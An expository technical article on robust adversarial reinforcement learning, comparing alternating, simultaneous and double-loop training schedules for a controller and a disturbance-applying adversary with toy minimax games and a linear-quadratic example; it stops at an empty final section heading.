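# Alternating training of a controller and its adversary: why the two updates interfere and how schedules are chosen

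## The game between controller and adversary, and how training takes turns

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller, a neural network, acts in a simulator and receives a numerical reward at every step, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Controllers trained this way often fail when the real machine differs slightly from the simulated one. A common remedy is adversarial training, in which a second learner, the adversary, disturbs the controller during training so that the controller learns to do its task despite the disturbance. The two learners usually take turns training, and each turn changes the problem that the other learner is trying to solve.

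In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained controllers for Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane and has seven rigid links and six motorised joints. At every time step, the controller reads 17 numbers (joint angles and velocities) and drives the joints, while the adversary reads the same numbers and applies a two-dimensional force to each foot. Each follows a *policy*, a rule that turns the current state into an action or into probabilities over actions. Training pushes the controller's policy toward a higher *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode, and the adversary's toward a lower one. The game is therefore zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses.

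Pinto and colleagues have the adversary apply forces because they reason that an error in the simulator acts on the robot like an extra push. For instance, a floor with more friction than expected acts like a force at the foot that opposes the motion. A controller that copes with every push of a certain size should then cope with many floors it was never trained on.

The *perturbation budget* limits what the adversary may do, which here means how large its forces can be. With a budget of zero, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning, but if the budget is very large, no controller can walk and there is nothing to learn from. A budget can also limit other kinds of disturbance. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) let the adversary falsify what the controller observes, as long as no single reading changes by more than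 a fixed amount $\epsilon$.

The idea of training a controller against an adversary is older than deep learning. It comes from H-infinity control, a branch of control theory that keeps the error small relative to the size of any possible disturbance. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Morimoto and Doya, 2005) brought it into reinforcement learning. In the earlier conference version, Morimoto and Doya trained a controller together with a "disturber" on a 1 kg pendulum. The controller could then swing up a 3 kg pendulum with thirty times the friction, which a standard controller could not.

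### The objective, and why the order of its operators matters

Write $K$ for the controller, $L$ for an adversary within the budget, and $J(K,L)$ for the expected return when the two meet. The *worst-case return* of a controller is

$$W(K)=\min_{L} J(K,L),$$

and robust training looks for the controller that makes this number as large as possible:

$$\max_{K} W(K)=\max_{K}\,\min_{L}\, J(K,L).$$

The player with the outer operator moves first. In $\max_K\min_L J$, the controller $K$ commits, and the adversary $L$ then picks the reply that minimizes $J$. Swapping the operators makes the adversary commit first, which can only help the controller, so $\max_K\min_L J \le \min_L\max_K J$ always holds.

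Sometimes the two sides are equal. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, state the equality for games with finitely many states and actions, and Pinto and colleagues start from the same equality for their robots. Such a game has a *saddle point* (a Nash equilibrium), a pair $(K^*,L^*)$ with

$$J(K,L^*)\;\le\; J(K^*,L^*)\;\le\; J(K^*,L)\quad\text{for all } K \text{ and } L.$$

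Neither side can gain by changing its own policy alone.

Neural-network policies come with no such guarantee. The learner searches over network weights, the return is a bumpy function of those weights, and as Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, point out, the two orders then generally give different values. A tiny example from Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, makes the gap visible. Let the return be $\sin(x+y)$, where the controller picks the angle $x$ and the adversary picks the angle $y$. If the controller commits first, the adversary can always bring the sum to a trough, and the return is $-1$. If the adversary commits first, the return is $+1$. No pair $(x,y)$ is a saddle point, because at any pair at least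 one side can do better by moving. (Randomising closes the gap in this game: an adversary that draws $y$ uniformly from the circle holds the expected return at 0 whatever $x$ is, and a controller that draws $x$ uniformly guarantees the same 0.)

What does still exist is a *leader–follower solution*, also called a Stackelberg equilibrium: a controller $K^*$ that maximises $W$, together with an adversary that is a best response to it. Jin and colleagues show that a continuous objective on closed and bounded sets always has one. In a zero-sum game every saddle point is also a leader–follower solution, but the converse fails, and it fails in a way that bears directly on taking turns. Take another of their functions, with the sign flipped so that it stands for a return:

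$$J(x,y)=x^2-5xy+y^2 .$$

Suppose the controller and adversary start at $(0,0)$. With the adversary frozen at $y=0$, the return is $x^2$, so a training turn moves the controller away from zero, in either direction, to increase the return. But the adversary's best response to any $x$ is $y=\tfrac52x$, which makes the return $W(x)=-\tfrac{21}{4}x^2$. This is highest at $x=0$, so the controller does best by staying at zero when the adversary can respond.

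Huang and colleagues argue that a robust controller should aim for the leader–follower solution, because an engineer fixes the controller first and the world disturbs it afterwards. That seems right for robustness. A saddle point is convenient when one exists, mostly because it then doesn't matter which player moves first.

### The turn-taking loop

Nearly all published schedules are the same loop with different settings. The version below follows the algorithm of Pinto and colleagues and the more general template in the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024).

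```
start with some controller K and some adversary L
repeat for many rounds:
    repeat N_K times:
        run episodes of K against L         (L frozen)
        update K one step to raise J(K, L)
    repeat N_L times:
        run episodes of K against L         (K frozen)
        update L one step to lower J(K, L)
return K
```

The ratio $N_K:N_L$ is called the *update ratio*. Both policies act at every time step of an episode and take turns only in learning.

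| Schedule | $N_K$ | $N_L$ | What each update faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous updates | 1 | 1 | both updates use the old pair |
| One-to-one alternation | 1 | 1 | the adversary's update uses the new controller |
| Full best-response alternation | until $K$ stops improving | until $L$ stops improving | each side meets a nearly optimal reply to its own last policy |
| Double loop | 1 | until $L$ stops improving | the controller meets a nearly worst-case adversary |

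Simultaneous updates and one-to-one alternation both update the controller and adversary equally often, but they differ in which version of the controller is used to compute the adversary's gradient. With step sizes $\eta_K$ and $\eta_L$, both schedules move the controller to $K'=K+\eta_K\nabla_K J(K,L)$. The simultaneous schedule moves the adversary to $L-\eta_L\nabla_L J(K,L)$, while the alternating one moves it to $L-\eta_L\nabla_L J(K',L)$. Schott and colleagues call both schedules "simultaneous", although their own loop updates in turn, so readers can't tell from the label alone which schedule was used. A truly simultaneous schedule can use the same batch of episodes for both updates, which saves data.

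Full best-response alternation can cycle forever. In the sine game, the return is $+1$ after every controller turn and $-1$ after every adversary turn, however long training lasts.

The double loop is better justified. If the adversary has reached its best response, and that response is unique, then the slope of $J$ with respect to the controller equals the slope of $W$, so the controller climbs $W$ as intended. In the quadratic game, the slope in $x$ is $2x-5y$. With $y$ frozen at zero, this is $2x$, which points away from the solution, but at the adversary's best response $y=\tfrac52x$ it is $-10.5x$, which points back toward the solution.

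Running an inner loop for each controller update takes extra computation. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2022) studies a double-loop algorithm for linear systems with quadratic costs, in which the speed of the inner loop depends on the current controller. As the controller changes, the number of inner steps needed for a given accuracy could grow explosively, making the algorithm useless in practice. The paper proves that, for its problem, a fixed number of inner steps is enough for every controller in the relevant set. A similar proof is unlikely for a walking robot controlled by a neural network.

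Most schedules therefore fall in between. Schott and colleagues report that practitioners typically give the adversary more updates than the controller. Giving the adversary larger steps instead of more of them serves the same purpose. This is called *timescale separation*, and it keeps the faster learner close to its best response while the slower one moves. In the degenerate setting $N_L=0$, the controller trains against an adversary that never changes. This removes the instability, but the controller can overfit to one set of disturbances and stay vulnerable to all the others.

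### Why each learner's task keeps changing

From the controller's side the adversary is part of the physics. If $P(s'\mid s,a,b)$ is the probability that the simulator moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the controller acts with $a$ and the adversary with $b$, then the controller in effect lives in a world with the dynamics

$$P_L(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b L(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b),$$

with an integral in place of the sum when the forces are continuous. Update $L$ and these dynamics change, although nobody touched the simulator. The adversary is in the same position with respect to $K$. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes a fixed world, and here each learner has a fixed world only while the other is frozen.

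Recorded data is one of two things that go stale. *Off-policy* algorithms need less simulator time because they store many past transitions and learn from them repeatedly. In adversarial training, that store fills up with transitions produced against opponents that have since changed. Nakanishi and colleagues describe this problem for adversaries that falsify observations. The adversary learns from episodes of a frozen controller, but the controller later continues to change. Earlier alternating methods of this type therefore used *on-policy* algorithms, which discard their data after each update. These methods needed about twice the usual number of training steps because each side had to collect its own episodes.

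The value estimate also becomes outdated when the adversary changes. Most of these algorithms train a *critic*, a network that predicts how much return will follow from a given state and action. Suppose the adversary has been pushing the walker's left foot, and the critic has learned to predict a high return for standing on the right foot. When the adversary switches to the right foot, that prediction is too high, and the controller keeps relying on it until enough new episodes correct it. Recording the adversary's action with each transition helps only partly. The physics of the recorded step remain valid, but the value of the resulting state depends on what the new adversary would do next.

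No choice of $N_K$ and $N_L$ removes the tension between short and long turns. Schott and colleagues warn that training becomes unstable when the adversary changes too quickly between rounds, and that a controller trained too long against one frozen adversary forgets how to handle earlier ones and starts to oscillate. Shorter turns keep the controller from preparing too narrowly for an adversary that will soon be replaced, but they also make its opponent change more often.

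The problem persists. Wu and colleagues sampled 50,000 steps from a simulated walker's standard adversarial training and found that in many of them the walker had a low torso, poor posture and almost no forward speed. The adversary kept knocking the robot over, and a robot on the ground learns little about walking. They also report that disturbances increase the disagreement between the two critics that many current algorithms train side by side. Those algorithms use the lower of the two predictions to guard against optimism. The lower prediction equals the average of the two minus half the distance between them, so extra disagreement lowers the estimate and the controller learns from values that are too pessimistic.

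### How to test a finished controller

The return a controller earned against the adversary it trained with is poor evidence of its robustness, because the adversary may have been weak or the controller may have learned that adversary's particular behavior. Researchers therefore freeze the trained controller and test it in other ways.

The most demanding test is a *post-training adversary*: a fresh adversary that trains from scratch against the frozen controller, within the budget. Because the controller no longer moves, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, with none of the shifting targets described above. Pinto and colleagues ran this test on their robots. What it yields is an upper bound. Whatever adversary $L'$ comes out of the training,

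$$J(K,L')\;\ge\;\min_L J(K,L)=W(K).$$

Suppose a controller earns a return of 5,000 undisturbed and 2,500 against the fresh adversary (the numbers are invented). Apart from sampling noise in the average, its worst-case return is at most 2,500. It could be much lower, say 300, because this training run may have missed a stronger adversary. Running the attack from several random starts and keeping the lowest result can tighten the bound, but it is still only an upper bound.

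This makes controllers hard to compare. If controller A falls to 2,500 and controller B only to 3,000, B may be more robust, or it may just be harder to train an attacker against. Nakanishi and colleagues describe a similar problem with early defences against falsified observations, which made the policy smooth so that a small change in the input could cause only a small change in the action. The designers had no practical attacker that planned for long-term damage, and the defences proved too weak against the stronger attacks that were developed later.

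A test that needs less compute reuses an adversary from another run, where it trained against a different controller. The result is again an upper bound on the worst-case return, but usually a looser one, because the reused adversary never adapted to this controller's weaknesses. The test is mainly useful for detecting overfitting, which shows when a controller performs well against the adversary it trained with but badly against the reused one. It also lets a researcher compare several controllers against the same adversary, which separately trained adversaries do not allow.

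Researchers can also test a controller without a learned adversary by sweeping over physical parameters. Pinto and colleagues trained at standard values of mass and friction and then measured the return at other values, for some robots varying both at once. The result does not depend on how well an adversary was trained, so the lowest return on the grid directly measures the worst case among the settings tried. It does not guarantee anything about settings between or outside the grid points. It also does not bound the worst-case return against learned forces, because a heavier torso has the same mass for the whole episode, whereas an adversary can learn to push when the robot is on one foot.

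Linear systems with quadratic costs are the main case in which the worst disturbance can be computed without training an attacker, which might not find it. *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds on a known equivalence between robust control of such systems and zero-sum games. Control theory can solve those games with a matrix recursion, the Riccati equation.

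## Two-variable games in which every schedule can be computed by hand

Two learners can interfere with each other even when each adjusts only one number. In the two games below, the controller picks $x$ to lower a cost $f(x,y)$ and the adversary picks $y$ to raise it. Unlike the sine game, both games have a saddle point, at $(0,0)$, so any failure to reach it comes from the schedule.

### Rotation

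In the game $f=xy$, the slope of the cost is $y$ in the controller's variable $x$, and $x$ in the adversary's variable $y$. Suppose $x$ is positive and $y$ is zero. The adversary raises $y$ to raise the cost. Once $y$ is positive, the controller lowers $x$ and keeps lowering it past zero. The adversary then lowers $y$, and the pair $(x,y)$ moves around the solution at the origin. Nothing pulls the pair inward, because each player's slope depends only on the other player's variable.

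With simultaneous steps of size $h$, the update is $x'=x-hy$ and $y'=y+hx$, and squaring and adding gives

$$x'^2+y'^2=(1+h^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

Every step multiplies the distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1+h^2}$. Each step moves along the tangent to a circle around the solution, so it ends outside that circle. At $h=0.1$ the distance grows by only half a percent per step, but after 1,000 steps the pair is about 145 times as far away as it started. Smaller steps slow the growth but don't stop it. At $h=0.01$, 10,000 steps take the pair around the solution about as many times and leave it 1.65 times as far away as it started.

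Alternating steps behave differently. The controller moves first, and the adversary then uses the new $x$, so that $y'=y+hx'$. Substituting shows that

$$x'^2-hx'y'+y'^2=x^2-hxy+y^2,$$

which means that the pair stays on one curve forever. For $h<2$ the curve is an ellipse. With $h=0.1$ and a start at $(1,0)$, the distance from the solution stays between about 0.976 and 1.026, so the pair neither escapes nor arrives. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization*, state the general version for games of the form $x^\top By$, where $x$ and $y$ are vectors. Simultaneous steps diverge at any fixed size, while alternating steps stay bounded up to a size of $2/\sigma_{\max}$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of $B$ and measures how strongly the two players' variables interact. (The endpoint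 itself seems to be a slip. At $h=2$ the ellipse opens into two parallel lines, and the pair drifts off along them.)

Using the opponent's new position stops the divergence, and Lee, Cho and Yun (2024), in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization*, tried looking past that position, which might do more. In a one-sided version of their method, the adversary computes its slope at the point $x+\gamma(x'-x)$. Setting $\gamma=0$ gives simultaneous steps, $\gamma=1$ gives alternating steps, and $\gamma=2$ looks twice as far as the controller actually moved. On $f=xy$ with small steps, the distance changes in the long run by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(1-\gamma)h^2}$ per round. With $\gamma=2$ and $h=0.1$, 1,000 rounds shrink the distance roughly 150-fold, whereas simultaneous steps increase it by nearly the same factor. Lee and colleagues prove that such extrapolation converges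 on every game of the form $x^\top By$ if the step sizes are suitable, and it requires no extra gradients.

Averaging the iterates is an older remedy. Since $x_{t+1}-x_t=-hy_t$, the average of $y$ over $T$ rounds is $(x_0-x_T)/(hT)$, which falls like $1/T$ as long as $x$ stays bounded, as it does under alternation. *On the $O(1/T)$ Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves a rate of this order for games with an interior equilibrium, where neither player is at the edge of its allowed range. The rate can only describe averages, because the pair keeps circling. Neither an interior equilibrium nor averaging looks safe to rely on for a robot controller. An adversary with limited force will often push as hard as it can, which puts it at the edge of its range. And averaging two networks' weights does not produce a network that averages their behavior, so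 there may be no useful average to deploy.

### Overshoot

The second game adds a term for each player:

$$f=\tfrac12x^2+2xy-\tfrac12y^2 .$$

The objective now penalizes each player for a large value of its own variable, regardless of the other's choice, which favors keeping both $x$ and $y$ near zero. The controller's best response to a frozen $y$ is $x=-2y$, and the adversary's best response to a frozen $x$ is $y=2x$.

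Suppose $x$ starts at 1 and the players take turns training to completion, each against a frozen opponent. The adversary moves to $y=2$, the controller to $x=-4$, the adversary to $y=-8$ and the controller to $x=16$. Each move is optimal against the frozen opponent, but each round multiplies $x$ by $-4$, so after ten rounds $x$ exceeds a million.

Shorter turns fix this. A gradient step of size $h$ changes $x$ to $(1-h)x+h(-2y)$, which moves it a fraction $h$ of the way to its best response, and the same holds for $y$. The step size in this game therefore measures the length of a turn, and $h=1$ means training to completion. Simultaneous steps multiply the distance from the solution by $\sqrt{(1-h)^2+4h^2}$. This factor is smallest at $h=0.2$, where it is about 0.89, and it reaches 1 at $h=0.4$. Alternating steps converge with longer turns, as long as each player moves less than two thirds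 of the way to its best response.

A double loop first runs the adversary to its best response $y=2x$, which turns the cost into the worst-case cost $\tfrac52x^2$. The controller then takes one step of size $h$ down the slope $5x$, giving $x'=(1-5h)x$. With $h=0.2$, the controller reaches the solution $x=0$ in a single step.

The table gives the factor by which the distance from the solution changes per round, in the long run, for four turn lengths.

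| Step size $h$ | Simultaneous | Alternating | Double loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

At $h=1$ the double loop and the alternating schedule are identical, and both diverge. The cause is the controller's long turn, not the adversary's, because the adversary trains to completion in every row of the double-loop column, including the rows that converge. Against a frozen adversary, the controller's cost has curvature 1, and a full step of size 1 is right. The worst-case cost has curvature 5, because the adversary's reply raises the cost of any move away from zero, so the same step is five times too long. A double loop can therefore do worse than plain alternation, as it does at $h=0.5$, where it diverges while plain alternation halves the distance each round.

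Training to completion sometimes works. If the coupling term is $cxy$ instead of $2xy$, a full round multiplies $x$ by $-c^2$, so complete turns converge when $c$ is below 1 and diverge when it is above 1. In other words, they converge when each player's best choice depends more on its own costs than on the opponent. This may well be true for a controller facing a weak adversary, which could be one reason long turns sometimes work in practice.

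The same pattern appears in games with states and actions. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) recounts a result that Anne Condon published in 1990 for simple games in which only one player acts in each state. The players can cycle forever if both compute a best response in every episode, but the process converges if one computes best responses while the other uses policy iteration. Policy iteration evaluates the current policy and then picks a better action in each state.

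### Why alternation is faster

The eigenvalues of one matrix show both kinds of trouble. We get the matrix by putting the controller's slope and the negative of the adversary's slope into one vector and differentiating it with respect to $x$ and $y$. For the second game with coupling $c$, the eigenvalues are $1\pm ci$. The real part measures the pull toward the solution, and the imaginary part measures the rotation around it. Simultaneous steps converge only when $h$ is below $2/(1+c^2)$, so strong rotation requires very small steps even though the pull is no weaker.

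Zhang and colleagues plot a game of this type with $c=10$. Calculated by hand, the best step size for simultaneous updates is about 0.01. Each step then shrinks the distance to the equilibrium by only half a percent, so getting a thousand times closer takes about 1,400 steps. With alternating updates, the step size can be as large as 0.15, and the same progress takes roughly 45 rounds.

Their theorem extends this to games that are *strongly convex–strongly concave*, meaning that whatever the other player does, the cost curves upward in the controller's variables and downward in the adversary's, with curvature at least $\mu>0$. If $L$ bounds how quickly the gradients can change, the ratio $\kappa=L/\mu$ measures the difficulty of the game. Close to the solution, the number of rounds needed is proportional to $\kappa$ with alternating steps and to $\kappa^2$ with simultaneous steps. No method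 that uses only gradients can improve on the rate for alternating steps by more than a constant factor, at least when $\kappa$ is the only measure of difficulty.

Results that hold only near the solution are of limited use to somebody starting from random weights. Lee and colleagues removed that restriction by separating three sources of difficulty: $\kappa_x$ and $\kappa_y$ for each player's own variables, and $\kappa_{xy}$ for the coupling between them. To bring the squared distance from the solution below $\epsilon$ from any starting point, the schedules need, up to constants,

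$$\text{simultaneous: }\;(\kappa_x+\kappa_y+\kappa_{xy}^2)\log\tfrac1\epsilon,$$

$$\text{alternating: }\;\bigl(\kappa_x+\kappa_y+\kappa_{xy}(\sqrt{\kappa_x}+\sqrt{\kappa_y})\bigr)\log\tfrac1\epsilon .$$

The first expression is exact up to constants and the second is an upper bound. If the players hardly affect each other, the two schedules perform about equally well. When the coupling dominates, alternating does better, sometimes by a very large margin. In one of the harder settings among quadratic games with 100 variables per player, simultaneous steps needed about 104,000 gradient computations on average, alternating steps about 570, and the extrapolating method about 140.

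None of this applies directly to a neural-network controller, because the cost is not strongly convex in the network's weights. A strongly convex cost has only one minimum, but exchanging two of the network's hidden units, together with their connections, changes the weights without changing the policy, so the best set of weights is not unique. The theorems also assume exact gradients, whereas reinforcement learning has only noisy estimates from episodes.

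Alternation seems to keep its advantage in at least some neural networks. Lee and colleagues trained generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. On a dataset of bedroom photographs, simultaneous updates ended with an error score of 131 and alternating updates with 9 (lower is better). These networks are image generators rather than controllers, but in both cases neither side's objective has the simple shape that the theory assumes. A designer with no other information has good reason to prefer alternation, unless sharing one batch of episodes between both updates saves more episodes than the extra rounds needed by simultaneous updates would use.

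### Giving the adversary larger steps

The next family of results drops the requirement on the controller's side. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019), in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, allow the cost to have any smooth shape in $x$ but keep it strongly concave in $y$, with $y$ confined to a bounded convex set. Their schedule takes simultaneous steps of very different sizes. With $\ell$ as the bound on how fast the slopes change, $\mu$ as the curvature in $y$ and $\kappa=\ell/\mu$, the step sizes are

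$$\eta_y\approx\frac1\ell,\qquad \eta_x\approx\frac1{\kappa^2\ell},$$

so the adversary's steps are about $\kappa^2$ times as large as the controller's.

The controller aims to minimize the worst-case cost $\Phi(x)=\max_y f(x,y)$. When $f$ is strongly concave in $y$, the adversary's best response is unique and moves at most $\kappa$ times as far as the controller does. If the controller takes small enough steps, an adversary taking ordinary gradient steps can therefore track the best response. The gap between the adversary and its best response shrinks by a fixed proportion at each step, apart from a small addition caused by the controller's latest move. These gaps have a small total over the whole run, so the controller nearly follows the gradient of $\Phi$, as it would in a double loop, without needing the inner loop.

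The number of gradients needed to reach a point where the slope of $\Phi$ is at most $\epsilon$ grows like $\kappa^2/\epsilon^2$, or like $\kappa^3/\epsilon^4$ with noisy gradients. If the cost function is concave in $y$ but has no minimum curvature, the ratio of step sizes has to grow like $1/\epsilon^4$, and the number of gradients grows like $1/\epsilon^6$, or like $1/\epsilon^8$ with noise. In that case $\Phi$ can have corners, so the theorem uses the slope of a smoothed version. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2024) later analyzed smooth and nonsmooth problems together in *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization*.

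The guarantee covers only the controller, and only some controller visited during training, not necessarily the last one. This suits robust control, since the adversary is discarded after training. The game $f=xy$ with $y$ confined to $[-1,1]$, which Lin and colleagues name as meeting their conditions, shows both limits. Its worst-case cost is $|x|$. With small steps the pair still circles, and the adversary swings between $-1$ and $1$ forever, but the controller's swing has a half-width of only about $\sqrt{\eta_x/\eta_y}$. If the adversary's steps are 100 times as large as the controller's, $x$ stays within about 0.1 of the solution, against about 1 for equal steps. Full best responses do much worse. With $x$ also confined to $[-1,1]$, they jump from corner to corner of the square without end.

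Lin and colleagues also compared the single loop with a double loop on image classifiers trained against altered images. The double loop gave the adversary 20 steps for each step of the classifier, with a step size of 0.001 for both. The single loop kept the adversary's step size at 0.001 and cut the classifier's to 0.00005. On all three datasets, the single loop reached higher test accuracy in the same training time.

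In that experiment, a heavy enough penalty on large alterations makes the adversary's problem strongly concave. A designer could similarly penalise large pushes on a robot, but a network produces the pushes, and the return is not concave in the network's weights. The adversary can therefore get stuck on a mediocre attack when a much better one exists. Its best response can also change abruptly. If a slight change of gait makes a push on the right foot more damaging than a push on the left, an adversary that has specialised in left-foot pushes cannot follow smoothly at any step size.

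### Stability when neither side has a simple shape

*Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria with a Finite Timescale Separation* (Fiez and Ratliff, 2020) makes no assumption about the overall shape of the cost in either variable and analyzes only what happens near a point where both slopes are zero. The points worth reaching are *strict local minmax points*, where the cost curves strictly downward in $y$ and the worst-case cost over the adversary's nearby replies curves strictly upward in $x$. Let $\tau$ be the adversary's step size divided by the controller's.

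The quadratic game from the previous section, in which the controller does best to stay at zero but leaves as soon as the adversary is frozen, is small enough to test. Written as a cost it is $f=-x^2+5xy-y^2$. For very small steps the motion follows

$$\dot x=2x-5y,\qquad \dot y=\tau(5x-2y).$$

The determinant of this system, $21\tau$, is always positive, so the solution attracts the pair exactly when the trace, $2-2\tau$, is negative, which means $\tau$ must be above 1. With equal step sizes, the pair circles the solution in continuous time, but simultaneous steps of any fixed size spiral outward. If the adversary is even slightly faster than the controller, small enough steps converge. Training the controller to completion is impossible here because its cost against a frozen adversary has no minimum.

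Fiez and Ratliff prove the general result that a point attracts the two learners for all ratios above some finite $\tau^*$ if and only if it is a strict local minmax point. Other points that attract them at equal step sizes stop doing so once the ratio is large enough. Jin and colleagues had established the corresponding facts for a ratio that grows without limit, which cannot be implemented. A finite threshold allows a schedule that can be used in practice, and in one four-variable example from Fiez and Ratliff's paper the threshold is only 2.

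For a walking robot, the theorem gives a reason to try a faster adversary but little help in choosing $\tau$. The formula for $\tau^*$ uses second derivatives at the solution, which are unknown before training. The region from which the learners converge can be arbitrarily small, and the theorem does not exclude cycles elsewhere. It also requires two matrices of second derivatives to be non-singular, which in effect means that the cost has no flat directions at the solution. Many networks have such directions. For example, in a network of rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights does not change the policy.

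### A guarantee for policies

Daskalakis and colleagues proved the theorem closest to reinforcement learning. It concerns zero-sum Markov games, which have the same structure as the walker's game against its adversary but with finitely many states and actions and some chance of stopping at every step. Each player sees the state, its own action and the reward, and adjusts its policy by a basic policy-gradient method without needing to see the other's action. Each policy is a table with a probability for each action in each state, mixed with a little random exploration.

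If the controller's step size scales as $\epsilon^{10.5}$ and the adversary's as $\epsilon^{6}$, then after a number of episodes polynomial in $1/\epsilon$ and the size of the game, the controller's worst-case cost, averaged over all the policies visited, is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. This guarantee holds from any starting policies and concerns the true optimum, unlike the results of Fiez and Ratliff. It holds because, when the opponent is frozen, a table policy that no small change can improve is already close to a best response, so neither player can get stuck at a poor policy.

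The step sizes are impractical. For a tolerance of 0.1, leaving constants aside, the controller's step is about $3\times10^{-11}$ and the adversary's is $10^{-6}$, a ratio of about 30,000. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimise these exponents and expect that they can be improved. They leave open whether any method of this type makes the last policy converge, rather than the average one. The extragradient method, in which both players take a trial step and then use the slopes found there for the real step, converged with equal step sizes in their experiments, but they had no proof.

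The proof depends on being able to change the action in one state without affecting the others, as a table allows. A neural network shares its weights between states, so improving its reaction to a stumble may spoil its normal stride. The bound also grows with a coefficient that compares how often the players visit each state under best responses with how often episodes start there. A simulated walker usually starts in nearly the same upright pose and never in most of the states it passes through mid-stride, and for those states the coefficient is infinite.

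## A linear system that the wrong schedule destabilises

In the two-variable games, a bad schedule only moves two numbers away from the solution. When a controller runs a physical system, a bad schedule can also make that system unstable, so that its state grows without limit. Training then has to stop because the objective is no longer finite. *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2020) reports this problem even with linear dynamics, linear policies and exact gradients. The instability therefore comes from the schedule and the starting point, not from neural networks or sampling noise.

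### The linear-quadratic game

Let $x_t$ be the system's deviation from its target at time $t$, $u_t$ the controller's action and $w_t$ the disturbance. The system follows

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Cw_t,\qquad u_t=-Kx_t,\qquad w_t=-Lx_t,$$

so each policy is a matrix of gains, $K$ for the controller and $L$ for the adversary. The controller minimises and the adversary maximises the cost

$$\sum_{t\ge0}\left(x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top R_uu_t-w_t^\top R_ww_t\right).$$

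The first term penalises deviation and the second penalises effort. The third subtracts a penalty for every disturbance, which discourages the adversary from making large ones.

Penalising the adversary's disturbances restricts it as a perturbation budget would, and a higher penalty means a weaker adversary. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) studies an adversary with a limit on the average power of its disturbances, and begins by solving the version with a penalty instead of a limit.

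Linear policies are less restrictive than they seem, because under standard assumptions the game has a saddle point at which both policies are linear, and the controller at that point also withstands nonlinear disturbances. The cost is neither convex in $K$ nor concave in $L$, but Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019) showed in *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* that, under certain conditions, any stabilising pair at which both gradients vanish is the saddle point. Under those conditions, learners that keep the system stable cannot get stuck at any other stationary point.

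The example that Zhang, Hu and Başar use has a single state variable, with $A=2.7$, $B=-0.45$, $C=-0.15$, $Q=1$, $R_u=1$ and $R_w=2.0736$. Left alone, the deviation grows 2.7-fold at every step. With both policies in place, every step multiplies it by

$$a=A-BK-CL=2.7+0.45K+0.15L,$$

and adds $(1+K^2-2.0736L^2)\,x_t^2$ to the cost. If $|a|<1$, the costs form a geometric series, and the total for a starting deviation of 1 is

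$$c(K,L)=\frac{1+K^2-2.0736\,L^2}{1-(2.7+0.45K+0.15L)^2}.$$

The saddle point is at $K^*=-5.4957$ and $L^*=0.8834$, where the cost is about 34.

### Two kinds of stability

A controller is *stabilising* if the undisturbed system returns to its target, which here means $|2.7+0.45K|<1$, or $K$ between about $-8.22$ and $-3.78$. An adversary may still be able to destabilise such a system, so adversarial training needs more than a stabilising controller.

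A *robustly stabilising* controller must meet a stricter condition, which uses the H-infinity norm from control theory. Start the system at rest and let any disturbance act on it. Divide the total penalty for deviation and effort by the total charge for the disturbance, and take the square root. The norm is the largest value that this number can approach over all disturbances, and a robustly stabilising controller keeps it below 1. With one state variable,

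$$\|T(K)\|_\infty=\frac{|C|}{\sqrt{R_w}}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{Q+R_uK^2}}{1-|A-BK|},$$

where $T(K)$ is the closed loop, meaning the system with its controller attached. Two starting points from the paper show the difference:

| | $K=-4.6$ | $K=-6.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed factor $2.7+0.45K$ | $0.63$ | $-0.27$ |
| $\sqrt{1+K^2}$ | $4.707$ | $6.675$ |
| Norm | $\frac{0.15}{1.44}\cdot\frac{4.707}{0.37}=1.325$ | $\frac{0.15}{1.44}\cdot\frac{6.675}{0.73}=0.953$ |

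Both controllers are stabilising, but only the second is robustly stabilising.

A steady push shows why the threshold is 1. Against $K=-4.6$, a constant disturbance of size $w$ holds the deviation at $0.15w/0.37$, or about $0.405w$. This adds $22.16\times0.405^2w^2\approx3.64w^2$ to the penalty at every step, while the charge is only $2.07w^2$. The adversary gains on every step, so by pushing forever it can make the worst-case cost infinite. Against $K=-6.6$, the most damaging push changes sign at every step. It adds only $1.88w^2$ per step, which is less than the charge, so the adversary would lose by pushing forever.

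For this system, the norm is below 1 when $K$ is between about $-6.66$ and $-4.95$, which is less than two fifths of the stabilising range.

### Two runs that fail

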